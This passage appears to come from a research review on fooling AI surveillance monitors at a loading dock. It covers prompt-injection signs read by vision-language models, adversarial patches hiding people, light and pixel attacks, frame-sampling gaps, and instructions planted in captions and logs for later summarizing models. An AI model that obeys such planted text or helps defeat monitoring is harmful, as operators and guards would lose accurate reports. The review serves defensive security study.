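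Orders seem to work better when they address the model by its name. In a small trial with four chatbots, all four obeyed an order addressed to the name they had been given, and none obeyed one addressed to another name. Two obeyed an order with no name. Many monitors may have no name, so part of this effect might not carry over to the dock.

Ling and colleagues first tested ten models in two simulators, one of city streets and one of indoor rooms, on question answering, planning and navigation. The attack succeeded at least 70 percent of the time in 47 of the 60 combinations of model, simulator and task, with a top rate of 98 percent. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the main exception, at 16 to 35 percent. Attack methods that depend on knowing the question, including SceneTAP, did much worse when the question changed. Since the same wording worked on models from several companies, an attacker may not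 need to know which model a monitor uses.

The study counts an attack as successful whenever the attacker's target word appears anywhere in the answer, so a model that only reported what the sign said could count as fooled. The tables also don't show how often the word appears for the same scenes without a sign. Models may therefore obey the signs somewhat less often than the reported rates suggest.

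Larger signs worked much better. When the object carrying the text filled 13 percent of the simulated picture, success ranged from 72 to 98 percent across six models. At 5 percent of the picture, success ranged from 0 to 84 percent, and at 3 percent, from 0 to 38 percent. Turning the text by 45 degrees cut success to between 34 and 65 percent, although human volunteers could still read it easily.

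Next, the team mounted a camera on a remote-controlled ground vehicle and tested real objects in an office, elsewhere indoors and on a road. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the same six models.

| Condition | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 81–99% at 1 m | 5–36% at 5 m |
| Viewing angle | 67–99% head-on | 3–31% at 60° |
| Light | 61–100% by day | 55–97% at night |
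| Blur from rough ground | 67–99% when clear | 25–55% when blurry |

Night made surprisingly little difference. Ling and colleagues call the attack highly robust to viewing angle, which is fair up to 45 degrees, where success rates were still 53 to 82 percent, but not at 60 degrees. The simulators also overestimated success at 60 degrees, where the sign worked against GPT-4o in 61 and 76 percent of simulated trials but only 12 percent of real ones. This is a reason for caution about simulated results in general, including those from CHAI's aerial search.

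The language of the text affected only some models. GPT-4o's rate was 95 percent for English and 87 or 88 percent for Chinese, French and Spanish. GPT-4-turbo's rate fell from 98 percent for English to between 19 and 24 percent for the other languages.

### Following a sign or only mentioning it

*Extended to Reality* (Li and Chen, 2026) uses a stricter measure. It sorts each answer into one of four groups: the model followed the sign's instruction, described the scene in the sign's terms, mentioned the text without being misled, or showed no effect. Only the first two count as successes. The attacker can photograph the place in advance, and the system only has to describe what it sees, much like the captioning at the dock.

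Li and Chen placed text on objects such as whiteboards in a real office, a home and a suburban neighborhood. They collected 216 frames, including copies that were blurred, cropped or changed in brightness. GPT-4o-mini gave a false description in 55.8 percent of cases and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 52.3 percent. Outdoors the rates were lower, at 50.3 and 43.3 percent, perhaps because of uncontrolled light and more complicated scenes. In one illustration, a whiteboard with an injected instruction led a model to describe a suburban street as a library.

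The position of the text mattered a lot. GPT-5 proposed positions for text in virtual rooms and streets, and Gemini 2.5 Flash then read the scenes. The text fooled Gemini in about 30 percent of cases when GPT-5 proposed a single position, and in about 60 percent when it compared several options and drew on earlier attempts. GPT-5 chose the positions without seeing Gemini's answers, so a position that works on one model often works on another.

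### Signs seen through smart glasses

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the broadest set of models in *Devil in the Lens*, a July 2026 study of camera glasses. They tested twelve models in six scenarios, first on 600 digital pictures and then on more than 200 photographs that they took through Meta smart glasses. The attacker knows the kind of place, such as a stairway, but not the wearer's question. GPT-5.2 judged the answers. In the navigation scenario, for example, an answer counted as a success only if the model gave the wrong direction without attributing it to the sign.

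Three of the scenarios resemble failures at the dock: a sign tells the model not to analyze the scene, gives a false direction to an exit, or says that a hazard such as a staircase isn't there. The table gives results for seven of the models on real photographs, taken in good light from no more than 2 meters away.

| Model | Declines to analyze | Wrong exit direction | Denies the hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
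| Qwen3-VL-235B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 23% | 88% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 42% | 31% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 0% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31% | 0% | 62% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15% | 0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4% | 54% | 0% |

The last column shows the closest result in any of these experiments to a missed event, because the model denies something plainly in the picture. Five of the seven models did so more than half the time. In the remaining three scenarios, the sign instructed the model to use offensive language, describe a person negatively or give a slanted account of an event. These signs usually succeeded less often, though Gemini 3 Flash gave the negative description in 92 percent of cases. A model's resistance in one scenario therefore does little to predict its resistance in another.

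Nearly all of these percentages are multiples of 1/26, which suggests that each is based on only about 26 photographs. There is no matching rate for scenes without a sign. The study's abstract gives 60 percent as the highest real-world rate, but its table contains several rates of 100 percent. The broad differences between models are more reliable than any single percentage.

In a separate test of viewing conditions, distance again had the largest effect. As the distance increased from 1 to 2.5 meters, Qwen3-VL-235B's rate fell from 67 to 29 percent, GPT-4o's from 26 percent to zero, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 41 to 30 percent. Dim light and a 45-degree viewing angle had smaller effects. Li and colleagues also report success with signs in Chinese or German, which a person nearby might not understand, and with fluorescent ink that shows only under ultraviolet light, which a person nearby might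 not see.

### When lettering becomes legible

Distance matters largely because it makes the letters smaller in the image. *Reading Between the Pixels* measured the effect of letter size directly. The team, from the technology company Cisco, rendered its harmful requests in twelve type sizes, as black text on white images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. As the type grew from 6 to 10 pixels, Mistral-Large-3's compliance rate rose from 15 to 73.5 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 1 to 22 percent. Larger type made almost no further difference. Unlike the compliance rates, this threshold reflects whether the models can read the text, so a similar one should apply to a sign at the dock.

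Among other kinds of damage to the picture, added noise, a gray background and halved contrast changed the rates by at most about three percentage points. A 30-degree rotation roughly halved the rates for three of the four models but did not affect GPT-4o. Heavy blur cut Claude's rate to 0.7 percent, but Mistral and Qwen3-VL-4B still complied about a quarter of the time. In a companion article, Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues caution that they used only one style of lettering, and that fonts, colors and the surrounding scene could change the results.

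### From moving robots to a fixed camera

Searches of research preprints and the web found no published test of a printed sign against an installed surveillance system. Ling and colleagues name video surveillance as a use for these models, but their physical tests involved navigation. Any estimate of how well signs would work at the dock is therefore an inference.

The attack should be harder against security cameras. The physical tests with stated distances stopped at 5 meters, where success was already low, and a security camera may be much farther from a sign. Larger letters can make up for distance, but they are more noticeable. A camera above a door sees a nearby shirt or sign at a steep angle, which makes it harder to read, while one farther away appears smaller.

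The software may then shrink the frame. Suppose the dock's camera records a picture 1,920 pixels wide, and the letters on a poster are 10 pixels tall. If the VLM receives a version 336 pixels wide, as LLaVA-1.5 would, the letters are less than 2 pixels tall and no model could read them. But a person who was 160 pixels tall is now only 28 pixels tall, the height of two of the encoder's patches. Relying on low resolution for protection would therefore make the camera much less useful for monitoring.

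Two common features of surveillance video remain untested. None of these experiments varied compression, which discards fine detail and may smear small letters. Ling and colleagues took photographs at night, but these do not represent cameras that switch to infrared, where some inks look quite different than by day.

A fixed camera also helps the attacker because its view hardly changes, so a sign can be tailored to it. In the landing task, this raised success from 73 to 84 percent. Tailoring requires pictures from roughly the right position and access to a similar model. A sign on a wall can also stay in view all night and appear in all 16 frames of every clip, whereas a robot soon drives past a sign. Qi and colleagues found that text on every frame badly misled video models, though they added the text digitally.

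Not knowing the prompt is probably the smaller obstacle for an attacker, since Ling and colleagues succeeded without it and a monitor's question is easy to guess. A large, legible sign is therefore a realistic threat to a fixed camera that relies on a susceptible model. However, the published rates all describe single pictures or robot decisions, so they can't be used to estimate how often a monitor would miss an event.

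### Do newer models resist signs?

The newest models with results for physical signs are Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-VL-235B, and their results are mixed. Gemini 3 Flash did better than Gemini 2.5 Flash in two scenarios, almost never obeying a sign that told it not to analyze the scene and never denying a hazard, but it gave the wrong exit direction more than twice as often. Qwen3-VL-235B was more susceptible than the older, smaller Qwen2.5-VL-72B, whose attack success rates in the three scenarios were 31, 77 and 100 percent.

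The evidence for later models is all digital. For example, Lee and colleagues used added text to reverse verdicts by GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. Developers' system cards for their flagship models may include tests of image injection, but this comparison does not draw on the cards from late 2026. It is unclear whether the strongest current models would resist a sign at the dock, so a buyer would have to test the exact model and prompt in use.

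## How can an event go unreported without any written instruction?

A VLM that ignored every sign at the loading dock could still miss an intruder. A printed pattern can keep software from detecting the person who wears it. Colored light or tiny pixel changes can distort what a model extracts from a picture. The pixel changes require access to the video stream, but patterns and light work from in front of the camera. Even without an attack, a short visit can fall between the frames that the model receives.

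### How a pattern hides a person

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern computed to make a model miss or misplace an object. Engineers at KU Leuven in Belgium designed an early one, a colorful patch worn around the neck that hid test subjects from object-detection software (World Economic Forum, 2019).

A detector computes its score for "person" from the pixels in an image. Anyone with a copy of the detector can therefore calculate how the score would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter or darker. To make a patch, a computer starts with an arbitrary square, pastes it onto people in many photographs and runs the detector on them. It then changes every pixel in the square slightly in the direction that lowers the score, and repeats the process many times. Because the same square has to work on all the photographs, its effect depends little on any one person's pose or background.

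Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, expressed the goal as a single quantity that the computer makes as small as possible:

*L* = *S* + *aP* + *bR*

*S* measures how strongly the model responds to the person. *P* grows when the patch contains colors that a printer can't reproduce, and *R* grows when neighboring pixels differ sharply. The weights *a* and *b* are small, so hiding the person takes priority. The team also randomly rotated the patch and changed its brightness so that it would work on a turning body and in uneven light.

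For a detector, *S* is the highest confidence score for "person". A VLM has no such score, so the team used the probability that the model starts to write the coordinates of a box around the person. The patches for detectors had fine, busy patterns, while those for VLMs had features that looked a little like text.

### Eleven models under the same attack

Liang and colleagues used this method against six detectors and five VLMs, making a separate patch for each. The VLMs had at most about 3 billion parameters, so they were small enough to run on hardware near a camera. Each VLM had to return a box around the one person in the picture, a different task from answering the dock's yes-or-no question. Each patch was about as large as a print on a shirt and left the head and limbs visible.

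Any square on a person's chest hides part of the person, and that alone may cause a model to miss them. The team therefore first ran every model on the same pictures with a plain gray square, and kept only those in which the model still found the person. The conditional attack success rate is the share of these pictures in which the model missed the person once the patch replaced the gray square. If a model finds the person in 300 pictures with the gray square and misses the person in 60 of them with the patch, the rate is 20 percent.

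The rate ranged from 9.2 to 57.7 percent for the VLMs and from 18.2 to 78.3 percent for the detectors. Liang and colleagues divided the failures into omission (no box), substitution (a box around the patch) and displacement (a box around neither the person nor the patch). The table shows eight of the eleven models.

| Model | Type | All failures | Omission | Substitution | Displacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
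| YOLO11s | Detector | 78.3% | 72.8% | 0.0% | 5.5% |
| Grounding DINO Tiny | Detector | 63.6% | 49.4% | 3.4% | 10.8% |
| Grounding DINO Base | Detector | 54.9% | 29.9% | 10.7% | 14.3% |
| YOLO-World | Detector | 18.2% | 15.6% | 0.7% | 1.8% |
| InternVL3-2B | VLM | 57.7% | 56.7% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | VLM | 55.2% | 53.4% | 0.0% | 1.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | VLM | 20.1% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 18.7% |
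| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | VLM | 9.2% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 8.1% |

Failure rates vary more within each family of models than between the families, so replacing a detector with a VLM gives no dependable protection. Among the VLMs, the attack's success depends largely on how the model writes a box. InternVL3 and PaliGemma write a special token before the coordinates, and a patch that makes this token unlikely removes the whole box. The other three VLMs write coordinates as ordinary text and nearly always produce some box, which the patch can only move. Their lower failure rates may therefore mean that this attack is poorly suited to them, not that they are more robust. Liang and colleagues did not test other goals, such as making a model answer that nobody is there.

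The failure rate also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, so a single rate describes a model poorly, even for one fixed patch. MiniCPM-V failed on 9.2 percent of pictures with the prompt the team had optimized its patch for, and on 42.7 percent with a different request for the same box. InternVL3's rate fell from 57.7 to 28 percent when the team reworded its prompt.

The team pasted all these patches into the pictures digitally, never printed one, and had full access to every model. A real shirt folds and stretches, and an intruder may not know which model the dock uses, so the patches would probably succeed less often at a real dock. The pictures also included people in shirts with adversarial patterns that other researchers had optimized against older detectors. Those patterns had no effect, and every model found at least 95 percent of the people wearing them. A pattern can evidently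 stop working when an operator changes the model.

Grounding DINO's results matter most for NVIDIA's alert-verification design, where that detector chooses which clips the VLM reviews. If a patch hides the intruder from the detector, the VLM never receives the clip. Liang and colleagues accepted Grounding DINO's boxes at a minimum confidence of 0.3, while NVIDIA's example requires 0.5. A patch doesn't have to lower the detector's confidence as far to get below 0.5, so the miss rate could be even higher than in the test, though NVIDIA's version of the detector may differ from those tested.

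### Which failures would an alarm notice?

Liang and colleagues consider omission the least dangerous failure because downstream software can detect a missing box, whereas a misplaced box looks like a correct one. That is true for a robot that follows a person and should receive a box in every frame. But at the dock at 2 a.m., an empty doorway also produces no box, so the software cannot tell when one has been omitted.

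A misplaced box does less harm if the rule alerts the guard to any person, because the box still has the label "person" and triggers the alert. A rule that requires the box to cross the door line will fail if the patch moves the box to the far wall.

Qwen3-VL-2B never failed to report a person, but this is weak evidence of reliability because every test picture contained a person and the prompt told the model to locate one. According to Liang and colleagues, models of this type write coordinates whether or not the target is visible. A monitor that reports a person in every frame, including empty ones, would never omit an intruder, but its alerts would be useless.

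The kind of failure can also change with the scene. The team tried the same patches on 999 street pictures from vehicle cameras, none of which it had used to make the patches. InternVL3's omissions fell from 56.7 to 4.6 percent, and its displacements rose from 1.0 to 29.5 percent. But InternVL3 found only 28 percent of the pedestrians when they wore no patch, so its rates come from the 305 pictures it could handle when a gray square replaced the patch. YOLO11s still failed by omission, on 81.5 percent of its pictures.

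### Patterns against Flock cameras

In 2026 several people tried such patterns on cameras outside the laboratory. The best-known target is Flock Safety, whose roadside cameras read license plates across the United States. Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity professional in Kansas City, runs a project called noRecognition. Its software generates patterns for clothes and cars, tests them against detection programs, and adjusts them if the programs still recognize the object underneath.

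TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) reported the first public test, at the Def Con security conference in August. Swearingen and the video producers Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with the pattern and drove it past a Flock camera. Swearingen said of the test that "we proved it was effective."

The video supports a weaker claim. According to Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026), the camera's software classified the bare car as a vehicle with more than 90 percent confidence. The camera still detected the car after the team wrapped the bodywork, and at some moments the pattern seemed to make no difference. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view.

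Covering the windows also hides a feature that helps make a car look like a car. Carscoops doesn't describe a test with a plain wrap over the whole vehicle, the equivalent of the gray square. The test therefore shows that a fully covered Yaris got past one camera, but not how much the pattern contributed.

Several other claims rest on Swearingen's word. He says the camera saves no photograph when its confidence is below 75 percent. He also says he has run about 31 million tests, and that his patterns have beaten all 11 open-source detection programs he tried, including software used in systems associated with Flock, the body-camera maker Axon and the face-search company Clearview AI. But he told Fast Company Middle East that a pattern that beats one model often fails against others, and that he is still looking for one that works across many. He also has a financial stake in the project,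 having raised more than $40,000 on Kickstarter against a goal of $5,000.

The artist Simon Weckert has made a shirt with blurry green and pink shapes. Koebler (2026), in *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*, describes standing before a camera whose software drew a green box around him with the label "PERSON". The box vanished when he held the shirt in front of himself and came back when he took it away. He observed this first-hand and repeated it on the spot, but with only one demonstration camera. Any shirt held up this way would also cover much of the body, so the printed pattern may not have caused the box to vanish.

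### Privacy and policing

These patterns hide a person or car from automatic detection, but the camera still records them, and anyone who knows when and where to look can find them in the footage. The dispute is over whether people should be able to escape automatic detection.

Swearingen calls privacy "a fundamental right" and wants people to be able to opt out of tracking. He told TechCrunch he had felt uneasy about attending a protest because cameras might follow the participants. Weckert designed the shirt after police installed object-recognition cameras at Kottbusser Tor, a busy subway stop in Berlin. He fears software that detects people lying on the ground will send police to homeless people.

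The record of license-plate cameras gives these worries some support. *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (Tsui, 2026) cites serious misuse and dangerous errors, including officers who used the technology for stalking. TechRadar's *‘I’m sorry the system has failed you’* reports that Flock's chief executive has admitted that police abused the system but insists that "we're not Big Brother".

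Operators argue that software can search far more video than people could watch. TechSpot notes that police use it to find vehicles and people of interest, and that companies use it in parking lots and other places. A clothing pattern that works for a protester also works for a burglar, and an operator cannot tell from the pattern which of them is wearing it.

The privacy argument is strongest on public streets, where people can't realistically avoid the cameras and never agreed to the tracking. It is much weaker for someone inside a closed warehouse at night. A street-facing camera will probably film people who wear such patterns for lawful reasons, and an operator who treats every strange shirt as evidence of an attack will bother them.

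### Colored light

Light can alter a picture without a printed object in the scene. In *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) searched for small triangles of colored light that make a model misidentify an object. Their software tried many triangles, kept those that most reduced the model's confidence in the right answer, and combined their positions, shapes and colors to make new ones.

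In the digital tests, the team drew the triangles onto 300 ordinary photographs and asked four CLIP models to choose the right label for each from a list of 80. Accuracy fell from 93–98 percent to 11–36 percent. An earlier method that imitates natural spots of light lowered the same models' accuracy by at most 3 percentage points, so the larger drop came mainly from the search for a harmful triangle.

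The pictures also misled VLMs that take their image encoders from such models. LLaVA-1.6's question-answering score, as judged by GPT-4, fell from 64 to 26 percent, and its captioning score fell from 72 to 56 percent.

Zhao and colleagues then projected colored triangles onto real household objects and filmed them with a phone on a tripod. One model described a bowl on a shelf as a coffee table with a built-in sink, and another took a backpack for a vase. This version of the attack needs no access to the video stream, so a scene attacker could use it. However, the team had first filmed each object from the same position and computed a triangle for that view.

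The published physical results are selected successes, with no overall success rate. They involve stationary objects rather than people, and the VLMs tested are several years old. An intruder walking through the doorway would soon move out of a fixed spot of light. A beam could more plausibly disguise something stationary, such as a door left open, but that is also untested.

### Changes too small to see

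In *y* = *f*(*x*, *p*), a stream attacker can leave the operator's prompt *p* unchanged and directly alter the pixels of the picture *x* by amounts that a person would not notice.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models*, used this kind of change to make a model carry out a different task from the one in the prompt. They targeted layers in the middle of the model, where information from the picture and the text combines. At the dock, the operator would ask whether anyone came in, and the VLM would respond as though asked about something else. The picture contains no readable command, so software that searches it for text would find nothing.

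The attack succeeded in 66 percent of trials against models whose internals the attacker could not inspect, compared with an average of about 17 percent for four earlier methods. The attacker computes the change beforehand on publicly available models, but has to know the operator's prompt and the exact original picture, and then submit the altered version, so a poster cannot carry out this attack. On live video, someone would have to alter frames as they arrive, which is much harder than preparing one image file.

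In *FrameShield*, Nafez, Vasei and colleagues (2025) attacked seven surveillance systems with tiny changes to the input. These systems score how abnormal each video frame looks. Most are not VLMs, though one, VAD-CLIP, uses CLIP to compare frames with text. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal frame scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, which is 50 percent for guessing.

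On five collections of footage, the systems scored between 80 and 99 percent before the attack and between 0 and 12 percent after it. VAD-CLIP fell from 88 to 8 percent on UCF-Crime. Scores this far below 50 percent mean the attack reversed the ranking, so the systems rated the crimes as more normal than the ordinary footage.

The attack changed each pixel by at most half of one brightness step, on a scale from 0 to 255. Ordinary video files store brightness in whole steps, so saving the altered frames would round most of these changes away. Someone attacking a video stream would have to make slightly larger changes, which should still be invisible, or alter the pixel values after the software has decoded the video. Video compression could also remove some of the effect. The attack also required full access to the detector's internals and knowledge of which frames were abnormal. The result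 shows how fragile these detectors are in the worst case, but not how often a real attacker would succeed.

Pixel changes also leave the intruder visible to a guard watching the screen, so an attacker who can alter the dock camera's stream would do better to replay old footage.

### A 4-second visit

Suppose the VLM receives one frame every 8 seconds, and someone opens the dock door, grabs a parcel and leaves, all in 4 seconds. If the visit begins during the first 4 seconds after a frame, it ends before the next one. If it begins later, it appears in a single frame. For a visit at a random time, the chance that the VLM receives no evidence of it is therefore one half.

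If an event lasts *d* seconds and frames are *g* seconds apart, the chance that no frame captures it is 1 − *d*/*g* when *d* is smaller than *g*, and zero otherwise. With frames 8 seconds apart, a 2-second visit to the dock is missed 75 percent of the time and a 6-second visit 25 percent of the time. Anyone who stays for more than 8 seconds appears in at least one frame.

The gap between sampled frames depends on the operator's settings. At one frame per second, the rate that Cavasin and colleagues used, a 4-second visit appears in about four frames. Systems that take a fixed number of frames are more likely to miss a brief visit as the video gets longer. With 32 frames from an hour of video, the gaps last nearly 2 minutes, and the chance of missing a 4-second visit rises to about 97 percent.

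An intruder who learned exactly when the dock's software samples frames could pass between them undetected every time. Sampling at irregular times would remove that advantage, but lowering the average chance of a miss would require more frames.

### Why models miss what they receive

Measured omission rates are well above 50%. In *Failures to Surface Harmful Contents in Video Large Language Models* (2025), Cao, Song and colleagues, a different team from SceneTAP's, added clips of violence, crime or pornography to 200 harmless videos. The clips were clearly visible to people. The team asked five open video models directly whether each video contained that kind of material and counted a "no" as an omission.

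| How the added clip appeared | Violence omitted | Crime omitted |
|---|---|---|
| Full screen for 4 seconds | 99% | 91% |
| In a corner of every frame | 98% | 87% |
| Half-transparent, over the whole of every frame | 93% | 82% |

These are averages over the five models. For individual models, the omission rate for violence and crime exceeded 90 percent in 21 of 30 cases.

Sampling explains only part of the first row. If the frames were 8 seconds apart, as in the team's example of a two-minute video, half of the 4-second clips would fall between them. Let *q* be the share of the other clips for which the model received a frame and still answered "no". The total omission rate is 0.5 + 0.5*q*. An omission rate of 99 percent for violence gives a *q* of 98 percent, and 91 percent for crime gives 82 percent. The real gaps varied with the model and the length of the video, so these values are only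 illustrative, but they show that the models must also have missed much of what they received.

Cao and colleagues list LLaVA-Video, one of the five models, as taking one frame per second, so a 4-second clip would fill about four frames. The model omitted the violence in every video and the crime in 85 percent of them.

Sampling did not cause the omissions in the corner test, because the added clip ran in every frame. The clip covered a fifth of the frame's width and height, or 4 percent of its area. Cao and colleagues attribute many of the omissions to compression. A model may average each block of four neighboring image tokens into one, which reduces a 14 by 14 grid to 7 by 7 and blurs small details into their surroundings. LLaVA-Video's omission rate fell below 20 percent only when the clip filled a quarter of the frame. A person at the far end of a wide dock view would fill much less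 of the frame than that.

Compression is a weaker explanation for the third row, where the violence or crime filled the whole picture from start to finish. The team suspects that the language model makes too little use of the visual information in these videos. They compared LLaVA-Video with its own image encoder on the same videos. Both handled harmless videos well, but the team could identify harmful ones much more often from the encoder's output than from the full model's answers. Some of the evidence was therefore inside the model but didn't affect its answer.

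A general tendency to answer "no" probably contributes too. In tests by Borodin and colleagues, InternVL3-2B, before its extra training, missed most of the abnormal clips, which were unedited. Cao and colleagues' main results don't include a separate omission rate for the original crime clips, so the share of omissions caused by the editing is unknown. In one further test, LLaVA-Video still missed some crime clips when they filled most or all of the frame.

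Even when a model answered "yes", its report could be inaccurate. When a model detected something, the team asked it for the time, place and nature of the crime. They published nine of the answers, and all nine gave the wrong time. In one case, a theft happened 51 seconds into a video shorter than two minutes, but the model gave a time of 59 minutes and described a woman in a hospital. A guard who received an alert like that might check the wrong part of the footage and dismiss the alert.

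All three ways of adding a clip require editing the video, so only a stream attacker can use them. But anyone who moves quickly or stays small in the picture can exploit the same weaknesses. Unlike an added clip, a real theft happens against the usual background instead of interrupting it, which could make it easier or harder for a model to notice.

All five models tested date from 2024 and none is proprietary, so the rates should not be applied to the strongest models of late 2026. But a newer model still can't report a visit that appears in none of its sampled frames. Choosing frames more cleverly may not be enough, since ShareGPT4Video selects key frames instead of evenly spaced ones and still omitted 95 percent of the violence and 98 percent of the crime in the 4-second test.

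An operator could close the gap by running a detector on every frame and sending the VLM only the moments when someone appears. At 30 frames a second, the detector would have 120 chances to catch an intruder who is in view for 4 seconds. But if the intruder wears a pattern that works against that detector, the pattern may hide them in all 120 frames, and the VLM will have nothing to review.

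## How can the scene corrupt the system's own records?

If an intruder gets past the loading dock's camera model, the captions usually don't mention the intruder either, so a manager who searches them later will find nothing. This is one of four ways the record can fail.

| Failure | Example at the dock | What an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| No entry mentions the event | A 4-second visit falls between two sampled frames, and the caption correctly describes the empty dock in those frames. | Speed or luck |
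| The entry is false | An intruder wears a courier's jacket, and the VLM records a delivery. | Access to the scene |
| The entry steers a later reader | The caption quotes a placard that contains an order to whichever model summarizes the night. | Access to the scene |
| Someone alters or deletes the entry | The caption for 2:14 a.m. disappears from the database. | Access to the records |

A tamper-evident log would expose only the alteration or deletion.

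### False entries

BBC's *Bus lane camera mistakes woman's sweater for number plate* describes an accidental case from Bath, England. A woman walked down a bus lane in a sweatshirt with the word "knitter" on it, and her handbag covered one of the letters. The camera system recorded the word as the number plate KN19 TER, and the council fined the plate's owner, who had not been in the city. When his wife called, the council first told her that the couple would have to pay, and it canceled the fine only after an employee opened the stored photograph. The system only had to read number plates and is not known to have used a VLM, but words in the scene still produced a false official record.

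A false entry can also be left out of later reports. Frigate is software that records and analyzes security camera video. According to Frigate's *Review Summaries*, a model saves a title, a description, a short summary and a threat level from 0 to 2 for each event. Reports the owner requests on longer periods include only events marked "suspicious". The default instructions assign level 0 to daytime deliveries and to service workers with uniforms or visible tools. An intruder in a courier's jacket at 3 p.m. might therefore be recorded in the database but left out of the weekly report. This should be harder at night, because the defaults assign at least level 1 to any unidentified person in a private area between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m. These are inferences from the documentation, not test results.

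### How a caption becomes an instruction

Stored injection is injected text that the system saves in a record and that steers another model when it later reads the record. Suppose an intruder carries a box through the dock door at 2:14 a.m., with a written request on its side that any AI summarizing the footage leave this visit out. The VLM ignores the request. It answers "yes", triggers the alert and writes an accurate caption that mentions the man and the box and quotes the request.

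The software stores the caption with its time and a vector that represents its meaning. On Monday the manager asks, "What happened last night?" The software retrieves the captions that best match the question and gives them to a language model along with the question. If *q* is the question and *c*₁ to *c*ₙ are the retrieved captions, the answer is

*a* = *g*(*q*, *c*₁, …, *c*ₙ)

where *g* is the second model. The words on the box are now part of one of the captions. Like the VLM, the second model has no built-in division between data and instructions, and if it obeys the words, the manager never hears about the visit.

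A VLM that resists instructions on signs can therefore still pass them to a model that doesn't. Copying may make the instructions more effective, because it turns text in an image into typed text. In Cisco's tests, GPT-4o complied with harmful requests much more often when they were typed than when they appeared in images. Some captioning prompts also include instructions to copy text, such as the instruction to note "visible text" in *QVAD* (2026), a system for finding unusual events in surveillance video.

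For the attack to work, the caption has to preserve the sign's words, the search has to select that caption, and the second model has to follow the instruction. If the chances were 50, 80 and 40 percent, each given success at the step before, the attack would succeed 16 percent of the time. A sign left in view all night improves the odds because it can enter hundreds of captions. *MemPoison* (2026) notes that software often summarizes or rewords material before saving it, which can break an attack that depends on an exact phrase. An ordinary request is more likely to keep its meaning when reworded.

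No published experiment appears to have traced printed words from a camera image through a stored caption to a wrong answer. The evidence that a model obeys instructions in a stored record comes from text systems.

### From one caption to a weekly report

The dock produces 5,040 captions a week, too many for most people to read. NVIDIA describes an agent that summarizes captions recursively, writing summaries of earlier summaries. At the dock, it might condense 30 captions into an hourly summary, 24 of those into a daily one, and seven daily summaries into the weekly report.

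Each hourly summary is based on 30 captions, so a single false one may be left out or reduced to a clause. An instruction in a caption can do more damage, because a model that follows it may distort the whole hourly summary. The model that writes the daily summary never receives the original captions, so it can't detect what is missing.

Searches can fail too. If an investigator looks for "person at the door" after a theft, the clip that shows the thief may not appear if its caption wrongly describes the dock as empty. An incident report based on that search would omit the clip. NVIDIA also describes using a language model to turn captions into a graph of people, things and the links between them. The false delivery could become a link between the courier firm and the dock, without the wording that might have made a reader suspicious. The caption, the summary and the graph would all agree,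 but they would all depend on the same 16 frames.

### Ordinary log injection

Attackers forged log entries long before language models read logs. MITRE's *CWE-117*, an entry in a public catalog of software weaknesses, covers programs that write outside input to a log without neutralizing special characters. In its example, a program expects a number and logs any input that isn't one. An attacker types some text, a line break and a second line in the log's own format. The second line then looks like a separate entry recording a logout that never happened.

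The dock would have this weakness if it kept its captions in a plain text file, one per line. If the VLM copied a two-line sign with its line break, the second line could look like a separate entry for a quiet clip at 2:16 a.m. MITRE warns that forged entries can hide an attacker's tracks, skew statistics or implicate someone else, and that unexpected characters can make a log unusable for automatic processing. The standard fix is escaping, which replaces each line break with visible characters that don't start a new entry.

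Escaping special characters doesn't solve the problem when a language model reads the logs, because an ordinary sentence in a correctly formatted entry can be enough for an attack. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues planted text in the logs of three test applications, where AI agents diagnosed faults and proposed repairs. In one application, the attacker's text could enter only through web addresses, whose encoding badly distorted it, but the attack still succeeded in 82 percent of trials.

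### What experiments on text logs found

The attack succeeded in 90 percent of 180 trials across all three applications, two kinds of agent and two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The attacker had no special access and only sent faulty requests that the applications recorded as errors. The planted text gave a plausible but false cause for the errors and suggested a harmful repair. When Pasquini and colleagues replaced the false explanation with ten standard prompt-injection wordings, none worked, and the agent identified the text as malicious in about half of those trials.

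*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) found a similar pattern when it tested GPT-4o-mini on synthetic security logs, with 120 malicious entries in each condition. Direct orders to ignore earlier instructions never made the model classify an attack as harmless, while false claims of authority and text that imitated the log's structure worked much better.

| Protection | Attacks classified as harmless after a false claim of authority | Summaries misled by imitated log structure |
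|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% |
| Tags that mark fields as untrusted data | 15% | 75% |
| Tags and a keyword filter | 22% | 27% |
| Tags and a fixed set of outputs | 33% | 38% |

The summaries most closely match the dock manager's question. A misled summary usually omitted the attack, played it down or concluded that no action was necessary, without explicitly calling the entry harmless. Software that searched only for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of these failures. The test covers one small, older model.

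*Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of which contained attacks. The attacks succeeded 83.4 percent of the time on average. Splitting the injected text across several entries, to get past filters that check each entry separately, succeeded 76.4 percent of the time. Combining input filtering, stronger prompts and output checks reduced the success rate to 8.4 percent. An attacker at the dock might similarly spread a message over several signs or clips, though nobody has tested this.

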